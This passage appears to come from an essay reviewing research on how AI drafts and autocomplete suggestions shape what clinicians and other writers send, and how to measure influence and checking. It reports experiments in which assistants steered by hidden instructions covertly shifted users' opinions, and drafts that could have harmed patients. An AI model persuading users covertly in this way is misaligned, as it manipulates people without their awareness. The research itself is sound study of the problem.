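Edits to visit notes seem to differ from edits to patient replies. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They found 713 edited passages and labelled each by what had changed, sometimes with several labels. Edits involved tests, procedures and orders in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 7% involved changes of tone or certainty.

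Many of these changes were small. One clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", which turned an established cause into a suspected one. On average, an edited passage contained about 2.5 insertions, deletions or replacements.

Clinicians may find errors in notes more easily than in replies, because a note describes a conversation they took part in. Guo and colleagues sampled only edited notes, and they didn't check whether the edits were right or what errors remained. Their study therefore shows that clinicians often correct clinical facts, but not how often they miss errors.

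### Scoring edits by what they change

One remedy is to weight each part of a draft by how much it could matter to the patient. Suppose a panel of clinicians assigns 1 to Anna's greeting, 2 to "with food now", 8 to the dose and 9 to "come in today", for a total of 20. In a 20-word draft, doubling the dose is one edit (5%) but affects 40% of the weight, while shortening the greeting takes eight edits (40%) but affects only 5% of the weight.

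The weights would be hard to agree on. The same dose change could be trivial for one drug and dangerous for another, and a panel would need to know the patient to judge how urgent a visit is. Weighting also misses decisions that the clinician leaves unchanged. The surgeon who left the timing at one week would get a weighted edit score of zero however heavily the panel weighted the timing. The score cannot show whether a clinician who left a dose unchanged had checked it, which is why Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafts.

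In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) score an AI draft by comparing it with a reply that a clinician wrote without it. The score estimates how much the clinician would have to edit the draft to get the reply they wanted.

For the first score, a language model compares each sentence of the clinician's reply with the draft to find matching content. A sentence with no match is one the clinician would have to add, and any unmatched content in the draft is content she would have to delete. Recall (*R*) is the share of her reply that the draft covers, and precision (*P*) is the share of the draft that she could keep. The content score combines them as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

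The second score compares the themes of the AI draft and the clinician's reply. A model assigns the sentences in both texts to eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, medical planning and logistics, or to a ninth label for anything else. A draft scores high if it covers the same themes as the reply, even if it says something different about them.

The theme score can distinguish a missing greeting from a missing treatment plan, but it weights all themes equally. It also misses the change to Anna's dose, because "take 10 mg" and "take 20 mg" belong to the same theme. The theme score would therefore be perfect, whereas edit distance would register one edit.

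The team also tested how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another, using 40 partly synthetic messages that three experts had each answered. These replies scored only 0.24 for content and 0.62 for themes. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that explained the themes, scored about the same, at 0.26 and 0.64. A colleague's reply might need as much editing as an AI draft, so heavy editing doesn't show that a draft was bad.

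These results make it harder to interpret light editing as agreement. If clinicians write such different replies on their own, one who sends a draft nearly unchanged has probably sent something other than what she would have written, though she may still agree with every word of it.

Drafts and clinicians' replies also differ in purpose. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and discussed medical planning in 19%. Of the drafts that three small models produced with minimal instructions, only 2% included questions about symptoms, but 82% discussed medical planning. A clinician who keeps such a draft may be giving the patient a plan when she would otherwise have asked a question first. Keeping 86% of it could therefore transfer much more decision authority than keeping 86% of a draft at Groningen.

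### Replies with and without a draft

*The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI drafts change what doctors tell patients to do. The researchers prepared messages from 100 invented cancer patients, each with a short medical history. Six oncologists each replied to 26 messages without drafts, then to 26 new messages with GPT-4 drafts that they could edit freely. The researchers didn't tell them who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases the oncologists believed a person had.

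The oncologists considered 58% of the 156 drafts acceptable without edits. They judged that 12 drafts (7.7%) could cause serious harm if nobody edited them, including one that could cause death. They made larger edits to the drafts they considered unacceptable or more harmful, so Chen and colleagues suggest that hospitals could monitor edit distance. It seems a sensible warning sign that drafts are getting worse, provided that clinicians still read them.

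The edited drafts still differed from the replies that the oncologists wrote on their own. Manual replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169 and edited drafts 160. Two physicians sorted the content into ten categories. Compared with the manual replies, the drafts less often contained instructions to come in or descriptions of something the doctor would do, and more often contained long explanations, advice on self-care and instructions in case things got worse.

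The researchers found no significant difference in the overall mix of content between the drafts and the edited replies, but a clear difference between the edited and manual replies. The oncologists added phrases such as "to come in" to the drafts, but not often enough to match their manual replies. The result is less certain for urgent visits. Two oncologists had answered 56 of the messages at each stage, and the fall in advice to come in urgently was statistically significant with one set of answers but not the other.

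This comparison measures how replies differ from those written without a suggestion, which a use rate or an edit distance can't do. Every reply in the second stage began from a draft, so the use rate was 100% by design. The average change in length from editing was small. Neither figure would have shown that doctors were asking fewer patients to come in.

The effect could be smaller in a real clinic, where clinicians ignore most drafts. All six oncologists also wrote their own replies first and edited drafts second, so fatigue or practice may have contributed. The study didn't establish which replies were better for patients. Some of the visits that appeared only in the manual replies may have been unnecessary and others important.

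In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of live use involving 122 physicians, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that access to drafts was associated with longer replies and more time spent reading, but no change in time spent replying.

Chen and colleagues also compared pairs of oncologists who had answered the same message. They measured agreement about content with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.10 for manual replies and 0.52 for edited drafts. Agreement should not have risen if the drafts had only saved typing, so the oncologists seem to have relied on the draft for decisions that would otherwise have depended on which doctor answered.

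More agreement among doctors may be good for patients. One eye surgeon in Sharma and colleagues' study expected a hospital to want all its doctors to give the same answer about when patients should come back after surgery. But he had in mind a guideline the hospital had chosen. If the prompt contains no such guideline, doctors may converge on the model's answer.

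## Email replies and the influence of suggestions that are not taken

A clinician who reads an AI draft and then starts from a blank reply doesn't count as having used the draft. According to premise 3, she decided everything she then typed. Email apps produce many more cases like hers, because a user who is offered three short answers to a message leaves at least two unused. Several teams have run experiments on whether suggestions affect the words people type themselves.

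### How Smart Reply picks three answers

Google released Smart Reply for phones in November 2015. Brueck (2016) reported in *Gmail Wants to Speed Up Email Replies* that by the following March, people were using it for 10% of the replies they sent from phones in the Inbox app. By May 2017, the figure had risen to 12%, according to Strope and Kurzweil. These numbers are nearly ten years old and come from an app that offered only short stock answers, so they are a poor guide to how much email AI writes today.

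The most likely reply to an email isn't always one that Google would want to suggest. An early version of its reply system suggested "I love you" in response to almost any email. To avoid such suggestions, Kannan and colleagues built the system's set of vetted replies from sentences that many users had written. They grouped the replies by intent, such as thanking someone or declining an invitation, and had people check the groups.

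When the model ranks these replies for a message, the software marks down those that would suit almost any message, such as "Yes!". It then uses the intent groups to remove near-duplicates. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), which describes a faster successor, mentions that the three suggestions typically come from about 100 candidates.

The model strongly favoured positive answers. Kannan and colleagues thought this reflected how people write email, since people often prefer to decline less directly. But they wanted to give users "a real choice", so the software replaces the third suggestion with a refusal when the leading answers include a yes but no refusal. Someone asked to join tomorrow's meeting might see two ways to accept and one to decline.

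Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. When Google turned off the rules for variety and showed the three top-ranked replies, the click rate on suggestions fell by about 7.5% in relative terms.

We can't convert a share of all replies into an acceptance rate without knowing how often people saw suggestions. Smart Reply offered suggestions for about 11% of incoming messages and accounted for 10% of mobile replies. The acceptance rate isn't 10% divided by 11%, or 91%, because the 11% includes messages that nobody answered and the system is designed to pick messages that people are likely to answer.

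Suppose people send 1,000 replies from their phones, 100 of them with Smart Reply. If 250 of the messages they answered came with suggestions, they used a suggestion for 40% of those messages. If 800 did, they used one for 12.5%. Each of these messages comes with three suggestions, so the acceptance rate per suggestion would be about 13% in the first case and 4% in the second. Both rates would be lower if we also counted suggestions on messages that people read but never answered.

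The denominator can also change when others repeat the figure. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, report it as 12% of all messages sent through Gmail, or about 6.7 billion emails a day. Google's 12% covered only replies sent from phones in Inbox.

Kannan and colleagues suggested that showing suggestions slightly too often may be worthwhile, because an unused suggestion has little downside. That is reasonable if an unused suggestion only takes up a little space on the screen, but it could also change what people go on to write.

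### Seeing suggestions and using them

Hohenstein and colleagues tried to separate the effect of showing suggestions from the effect of using them. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online work, discussed how the site should treat workers whose work clients had unfairly rejected. Each pair had to agree on the three best changes. The researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether to show Google's suggested replies. Suggested replies made up 14.3% of the messages people sent.

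We can measure the effect of showing suggestions by comparing everyone who had them with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used any. Messages from people with suggestions were slightly more positive, by 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers scored only the messages people had typed themselves, the difference was 0.019 and no longer statistically significant. They concluded that merely showing suggestions had not affected the tone of what people wrote.

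This is only weak support for premise 3. The difference in typed messages was still almost three quarters as large as the original one, and its margin of error included both no effect and an effect larger than 0.026.

The second experiment was a stronger test, in which another 291 pairs got positive suggestions, negative ones (such as "I don't get it"), Google's usual ones or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive ones. When the researchers removed the suggested replies, the remaining text hardly differed between the groups. *Human 2.0*, a review article on AI and well-being, is therefore wrong to imply that the effects of negative replies persisted after this removal.

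People seem to have written in much the same tone whatever suggestions they saw. But tone is a crude measure of influence, because a suggestion could change which new rules someone proposes for Mechanical Turk without changing how positive they sound. The software also picked the positive and negative suggestions at random from a list, regardless of the conversation, so they contained few ideas to borrow.

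The first experiment did find that people typed more positive messages when their partners used more suggested replies. Having a partner who used only suggested replies, rather than none, would raise the score by an estimated 0.208, or about 0.02 for every ten percentage points of use.

Partners who choose to use many suggestions may differ from those who don't, so the researchers couldn't just compare the two groups. They used instrumental variables, a method that let them rely only on the differences in use caused by the random draw. Because nobody knew whether their partner had suggestions, the researchers assumed that the draw could affect a person only through the suggested replies the partner sent.

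That assumption fails if seeing suggestions also changes what the partner types, so the method depends on something close to premise 3. If the premise is false, the estimate mixes the effect of using suggestions with the effect of seeing them. The random draw is still good evidence that giving one person suggestions changed what the other person typed.

### Words that go missing

Suggestions can also lead people to leave something out. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had each person write some image captions with word suggestions always on, some with suggestions only when the system was confident, and some with none. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted.

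The slides for *Predictive Text Biases Writers* (2021) describe two ways predictive text can change what someone writes. In one, the writer accepts a suggested word in place of the one she would have chosen. In the other, which the slides call a "skip-nudge", the system suggests the word after next, and she skips the word in between. For example, if she has typed "a" and is about to type "small dog", the keyboard may suggest "dog", and she taps it and leaves out "small".

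A log would show that the writer accepted a word she was going to write anyway, but the suggestion's real effect was to make her leave out "small". Neither she nor the system wrote that word, so its loss could not show up in a survival rate or edit distance. Skip-nudges, suggestions that could lead a writer to skip a word, occurred at least once in 69% of captions, though this seems to count how often the system made such a suggestion, not how often people dropped the word. The words at risk included "red", "white", "wedding" and "tennis". Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* describes the resulting captions as literally less colourful.

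### An assistant with an opinion

The suggestions in these experiments weren't meant to persuade anyone. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested an assistant that argued for one side. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned about a third to write without an assistant, a third to use one that argued social media is good, and a third to use one that argued it is bad.

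Whenever a participant stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the software prompted GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to continue the text. The continuation appeared in grey, and the participant could accept it one word at a time. Hidden instructions steered the model back toward the intended view even if the participant had been arguing the opposite. Raters found that 86% of complete suggested sentences supported that view, compared with only 62% of suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

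Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 compared with no suggestion. These shifts were in opposite directions, so influence, the difference between the outputs under the two assistants, was about 0.58.

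This alone doesn't show that the assistants affected what people typed themselves. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, 25% jointly with the model, and accepted 11.5% whole. Suppose the joint and accepted sentences leaned the assistant's way as often as its suggestions did, and would have resembled the control group's sentences without the assistant. By a rough calculation, they would then account for a shift of 0.20 to 0.25, out of a total of 0.29.

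A later survey provides better evidence against premise 3, because participants answered it without any suggestions on the screen. When asked whether social media was good for society, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said yes, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction. According to premise 3, participants decided these answers entirely by themselves, but the answers depended on which assistant the researchers had randomly given them.

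Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please the researchers. Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic in one short session, with a model far more slanted than most products. They expected the change in opinion to be temporary, but noted that people use real assistants repeatedly, which could add to the effect.

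Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who probably shared the assistant's view thought its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. A company therefore can't measure influence by asking users whether they felt influenced.

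### Writing in reaction to suggestions

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 19 people to find out how suggestions get into people's own sentences. They interviewed each person straight afterwards, replaying the whole writing session and pausing at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the person had been thinking.

Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. In this study, a suggestion appeared after a second or two, often before participants had finished thinking. One complained, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Participants began deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought.

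Participants often accepted suggested text they broadly agreed with, even if they would not have written it themselves, and then added examples from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant.

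Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its effect. Two participants disliked the assistant's view so much that they wrote against it, so they still wrote about the topic it had raised. The log would record a rejection followed by typing, as it did for Costa, the invented clinician who rejected nearly every draft but often changed her decision because of one.

The participants still felt in control because they could refuse or edit anything. One denied being influenced on the grounds that "I chose not to use some of its suggestions", which is more or less premise 3. They had the final say over every sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them while they were still thinking.

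This makes people's sense of control hard to interpret. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared whole-email suggestions with single-sentence ones. With whole emails, people mostly edited and saved time, while sentence suggestions let them keep a greater sense of agency and write more original content. The originality is encouraging, but people in the interviews also felt in charge when the assistant had supplied their topics.

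Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They sorted the suggestions and the participants' writing into 20 topics, such as loneliness or staying in touch with family. Each suggestion a participant saw on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about that topic in the finished post. Participants typed 1.95 of these words (44%) themselves. The odds that someone typed anything about a topic were 1.65 times as high if they had seen a suggestion about it.

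Some of this link probably reflects the writer's influence on the suggestions, because the model continues what the person has already written. Someone who begins a sentence about loneliness is likely to get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". A better test would compare how much people typed about each topic under the two randomly assigned assistants. Even that test could miss some influence, since a person who accepts a sentence about loneliness has less reason to type one.

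Judging from the logs, unused suggestions also take up a noticeable amount of writers' time. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the software had shown suggestions to the control group at the same kinds of pauses, they would have been visible for only 72 seconds. The researchers treat the extra 40 seconds or so as the minimum time people spent evaluating suggestions.

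### People who accepted nothing

About one in four participants with an assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted no suggestions. If their opinions shifted too, seeing suggestions must be enough to influence people. A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, which included several of the same researchers, looked into this in two further experiments that *Science Advances* published in March 2026.

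Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. One group wrote without help, a second got suggestions of about 24 words from a model that favoured the tests, and a third got no suggestions but read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

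On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the autocomplete assistant ended up almost half a point closer to the view its suggestions supported than people who wrote without help. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, this is good evidence that seeing an argument while writing affects people more than reading it beforehand.

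The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. The views of people with the assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's views didn't shift.

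Warning people about the bias, before or immediately after they wrote, made no difference to the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of those who got suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced".

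About 30% of the people who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions. Dolan reports that the shift occurred even among them. Williams-Ceci told him in an interview that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean that they shifted as a group or only that the average shifted with them included. If they didn't shift at, all, the other 70% must have shifted by up to 0.7 points on average to produce an overall shift of almost half a point.

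Even if separate results are available for people who accepted nothing, they are hard to interpret, because people choose whether to accept. In the 2023 experiment, those who probably agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text. In an invented example, an assistant argues for standardized tests and has no effect on anyone's opinion. Half of its 200 users start at 4 on the five-point scale and half at 2. Ninety of the 100 supporters accept some text, but only 50 of the 100 opponents do. Users who accepted some text would then average about 3.3 and those who accepted none about 2.3, even though the assistant changed no one's opinion.

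| Group | Supporters (4) | Opponents (2) | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted something | 90 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Accepted nothing | 10 | 50 | 2.3 |
| Everyone with the assistant | 100 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Control group | 100 | 100 | 3.0 |

People who accepted a suggestion are one point closer to the assistant's view than those who accepted none, even though the assistant persuaded nobody. Only comparing everyone who had the assistant with the control group gives the correct estimate of its influence, which is zero.

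In the same example, this bias may work against finding an effect among people who accepted nothing. They start out further from the assistant's view than the control group, so if they end up closer to it, the assistant probably moved them. But people may also refuse suggestions for other reasons, such as typing fast or having strong opinions, so we can't assume the bias always has the same direction.

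Recording opinions beforehand only partly solves the problem. Someone who first answers 1 on a five-point scale can only stay there or move up. If the people furthest from the assistant's view are the most likely to refuse its text, ordinary fluctuations will tend to move their answers closer to that view. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing these people with people in the control group who gave the same first answer.

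None of this affects the result for the whole group, which rests on random assignment. That result shows that suggestions changed opinions people later reported on their own, so premise 3 is false for at least some of what people write after using such an assistant. It is less certain whether a suggestion that nobody takes is enough by itself to change opinions.

### Withholding suggestions and varying them

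A company or hospital can estimate the influence of its own system with a randomized experiment. The simplest way is to withhold suggestions for a random subset of messages and compare all the replies in the two groups, whether or not people used the suggestions they saw. The difference measures the effect of showing suggestions, including any effect on clinicians who read a draft and then started from a blank reply.

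Smaller effects take more messages to detect. A hospital testing whether drafts change how often clinicians ask patients to come in would need about 90 messages per group to detect a fall from 70% to 50%, and about 6,000 per group to detect a fall from 82% to 80%. These figures assume the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

Withholding a draft for one message can't undo the effect of earlier drafts. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who sorted medical images with a biased system's recommendations kept repeating its errors after the recommendations were removed. A hospital could avoid this problem by randomly assigning clinicians, rather than individual messages, to receive drafts or not from the first day. It would then need more clinicians, since replies by the same person tend to be similar.

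Researchers can measure influence directly by changing the suggestions and comparing the replies people send. Google came close when it switched off Smart Reply's rules for variety, but it reported only the number of clicks. It could have shown some people who received an invitation two ways to accept and one way to decline, shown others three ways to accept, and counted how many in each group declined, whether they tapped a suggestion or typed a reply.

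If 30% of people declined when the suggested replies included a refusal and 22% declined when they didn't, the choice of suggestions would have changed the answer in a net 8% of cases. The acceptance rate could still be the same in both groups.

To measure how much a draft reply influences clinicians, a hospital could randomly vary it between options that its doctors consider equally good, such as a follow-up visit in three weeks or four, but it couldn't randomly suggest a wrong dose. Clinicians may have no strong preference between equally good options, so the draft might influence them much more there than where one option is clearly worse.

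### Recording the person's answer first

Researchers can also observe individual changes of mind by asking for a person's answer before showing the suggestion. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of cases where the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of cases where it agreed.

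Suppose the system agreed with people's first answers 80% of the time. At these rates, about 86% of people's final answers would match the system's. This acceptance rate would look high even though people had changed their answers in only about 7% of cases.

For answers that are numbers, researchers often use a measure called weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

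Suppose a customer emails to ask when an order will arrive. An employee would have said 10 days, the AI draft gives 20, and she writes 14. She has moved 4 days of the 10-day gap toward the draft, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The formula works less well for some other answers.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 10 days | 0 |
| 10 days | 20 days | 20 days | 1 |
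| 10 days | 20 days | 8 days | −0.2 |
| 10 days | 11 days | 13 days | 3 |
| 10 days | 10 days | 10 days | Undefined |

In the third row, the advice may have influenced her by making her push back, but in an average across many replies, this could cancel out someone else's move towards the advice. The fourth row shows that a small disagreement can produce a huge score. In the last row, the formula divides by zero, so it can't be used when the system predicts the person perfectly. An average can also hide very different habits. If half the employees ignore every draft and half copy every draft, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone met every draft halfway.

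Prose adds a more basic difficulty, because a final reply cannot be placed at a single point between the clinician's first version and the AI's draft. She might adopt the draft's dose, keep her own date for the next visit and add a new warning. Researchers could calculate a separate weight for each number in the reply, or have judges rate each text on a scale. If her first version scored −0.4 for urgency, the AI's draft 0.8 and the final reply −0.1, the draft's weight would be 0.3 / 1.2, or 0.25. But two replies with the same urgency score can tell the patient to do different things.

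Asking for an answer first may also change how people respond to the suggestion. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the writing task because people who have committed to a view may be reluctant to abandon it. And if, as the interviews indicate, suggestions have much of their influence while a person is still working out what to say, they will have less influence on someone who has already written an answer. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed" of the idea is his. An experiment that makes everyone do this may reduce the influence it is supposed to measure.

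## Whether the person checked before accepting

Two clinicians, Dahl and Evers, each receive an AI draft that tells a patient to take an antibiotic twice a day for a week. Dahl looks up the patient's allergies and kidney function, finds no problem and sends the draft unchanged. Evers sends it unread. The advice is correct in both cases, and both replies count as acceptances with an edit distance of zero and a machine share of 100%. But if the patient had been allergic to the antibiotic, only Dahl would have stopped the draft.

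Scrutiny means checking a suggestion before accepting it, closely enough to catch a bad one. Survival rates don't measure scrutiny either, so Baumann and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers kept more vibe-coded lines because the code was better or because they checked it less.

### Whether Evers transferred a decision

One can argue that Evers gave up no decision authority. The patient got the right advice, and if Evers would have written the same reply herself, the draft changed only how long it took her. She could have rejected the draft, and may have had good reason to expect it to be right.

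On the other hand, Evers would have sent whatever the system drafted, so its influence over her replies is as large as it can be. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the system has real authority even when it drafts exactly what she would have written.

The second argument is stronger on who controls the replies, because control also depends on what would have happened with a different draft, though the first is still correct that this patient lost nothing.

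Dahl's check doesn't show that she decided everything, though. Suppose she would have chosen five days of treatment but accepts the draft's seven because she considers that reasonable too. Her check has limited the system's influence by ruling out a dangerous reply, but the draft has still determined how long the patient takes the drug.

### Comparing good and bad suggestions

To tell Dahl and Evers apart, we need to see what they do with bad drafts. A good system produces few of these, so researchers plant errors and compare how often people accept good and bad suggestions:

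Discrimination = P(accept if the suggestion is good) − P(accept if the suggestion is bad)

Both rates matter, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. Suppose Dahl and Evers each receive 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are bad. Evers still doesn't read them, but she now discards any that look too long.

| Reviewer | Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Overall acceptance rate | Discrimination |
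|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 890 of 900 (99%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90% | 89 points |
| Evers | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90% | 0 points |

Dahl and Evers have the same acceptance rate, but Dahl rejects nine in ten of the bad drafts and Evers only one in ten, so Evers sends 80 more bad drafts. Evers still rejects 100 drafts, so even a fair number of rejections doesn't prove that someone is checking.

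*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. Her reliance level is the probability that she follows the AI when it disagrees with her own answer. Her "discrimination loss" is the gap between her results and the best results anyone could get with the same reliance level by choosing more carefully when to follow it.

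Researchers who study reliance on AI increasingly make this distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. It excludes studies that measured only agreement, since agreement can't show whether the person was right to agree.

People in such experiments usually do better than Evers but much worse than Dahl. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid recommended a left or right manoeuvre. Participants followed it 75.3% of the time when it was correct and 56.6% when it was wrong. The difference of about 19 points shows that they noticed some of the errors.

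### Physicians and drafts with errors

Biro and colleagues ran a test of this kind on replies to patients and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed AI drafts for 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician fixed all four.

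Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors in four drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Only five physicians flagged the error in the fourth, which attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

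Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians, at most nine, sent each erroneous draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted those physicians as careful.

After the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. These opinions are poor evidence of safety, because a physician who misses an error has no reason to trust the drafts less.

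The group's catch rates are more informative than any one physician's. A physician who catches half of all errors in the long run would catch all four or none one time in eight by chance. A full comparison would also need to count how often physicians changed sound medical advice in the other 14 drafts.

### What a simulation can say about practice

Clinicians may miss a smaller share of errors at work than the two thirds that physicians missed in Biro and colleagues' simulation. Mistakes in the simulation couldn't harm a patient, so the physicians may have read less carefully than usual. They also couldn't draw on years of knowing the patient. And clinicians at work ignore most drafts, so many bad drafts may never form the basis of a reply.

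Other differences could make practice worse than the simulation. The simulation had four errors in 18 drafts, or 22%, and a system that was wrong that often would probably not stay in use. When errors are rarer, people may stop looking for them. Biro and colleagues suspected that this happened even in their short test, because most of the drafts were fine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these results directly to practice, partly because the "AI" was simulated.

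Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

A hospital could plant errors in its live system, as long as the software intercepted any that a clinician tried to send. But the test might change the behaviour it measures. *Check the box!*, on AI in hiring, cites earlier research in which people who had encountered system errors during training checked more afterwards. More checking would be good for patients, but the hospital would then overestimate how much its clinicians check when there is no test.

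Simulations are more reliable for comparing conditions than for estimating how many errors reach patients. If physicians in a simulation catch more errors with one screen layout than with another, that layout may well help in practice too, even if both catch rates are different in practice.

### Asking for a reason

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) used planted errors to compare two ways of accepting suggestions. Students in a university data science course wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misstated what a result would mean, and the last recommended a structure unsuited to a proposal.

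The main comparison involved 129 students. The researchers randomly assigned 65 to accept or reject each suggestion and 64 to do the same and write a brief reason for each decision.

| Condition | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Discrimination | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points | 73% |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points | 64% |

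Writing a reason made the students much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. It cut their acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points, while the small rise for sound suggestions was not statistically significant. The overall acceptance rate fell by nine points, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the students had become warier of AI.

Simply making students decide on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Of those who had to decide on each one without giving a reason, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who had to write reasons. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. A log with a separate approval for every item is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered the items separately.

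The students' reasons show that a rejection can be right by luck. Of those who rejected the invented theory, 18 gave as their only reason that it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it, while 14 mentioned that the theory or its references might be false. Many of the 18 might have accepted the theory if it had supported their argument. A planted-error test would count all these rejections as detected errors, so testers should vary whether the error supports the person's view.

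Tao and colleagues can't say whether giving reasons helped students or whether the extra time did. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, but then they should have rejected more of the sound suggestions too, and they didn't. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the difference between the groups is more meaningful than the rates themselves. The work was also ungraded, so students may have had little reason to make an effort.

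### Reading time

Planting errors takes work, but many systems already log how long people take to accept a suggestion. A very short time can show that someone didn't read the suggestion first, since nobody can read a 160-word draft in one second.

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the time students took was a rough guide to whether they had checked, at least within each group. Among students who didn't have to give reasons, those who accepted everything took a median of 53 seconds, compared with 121 seconds for the rest. But students who had to give reasons and still accepted everything took 123 seconds, slightly longer than the more selective students in the other group. Their reasons were typically short and superficial, and they sometimes repeated the same one. A two-minute threshold for careful checking would have counted the typical student among them as careful.

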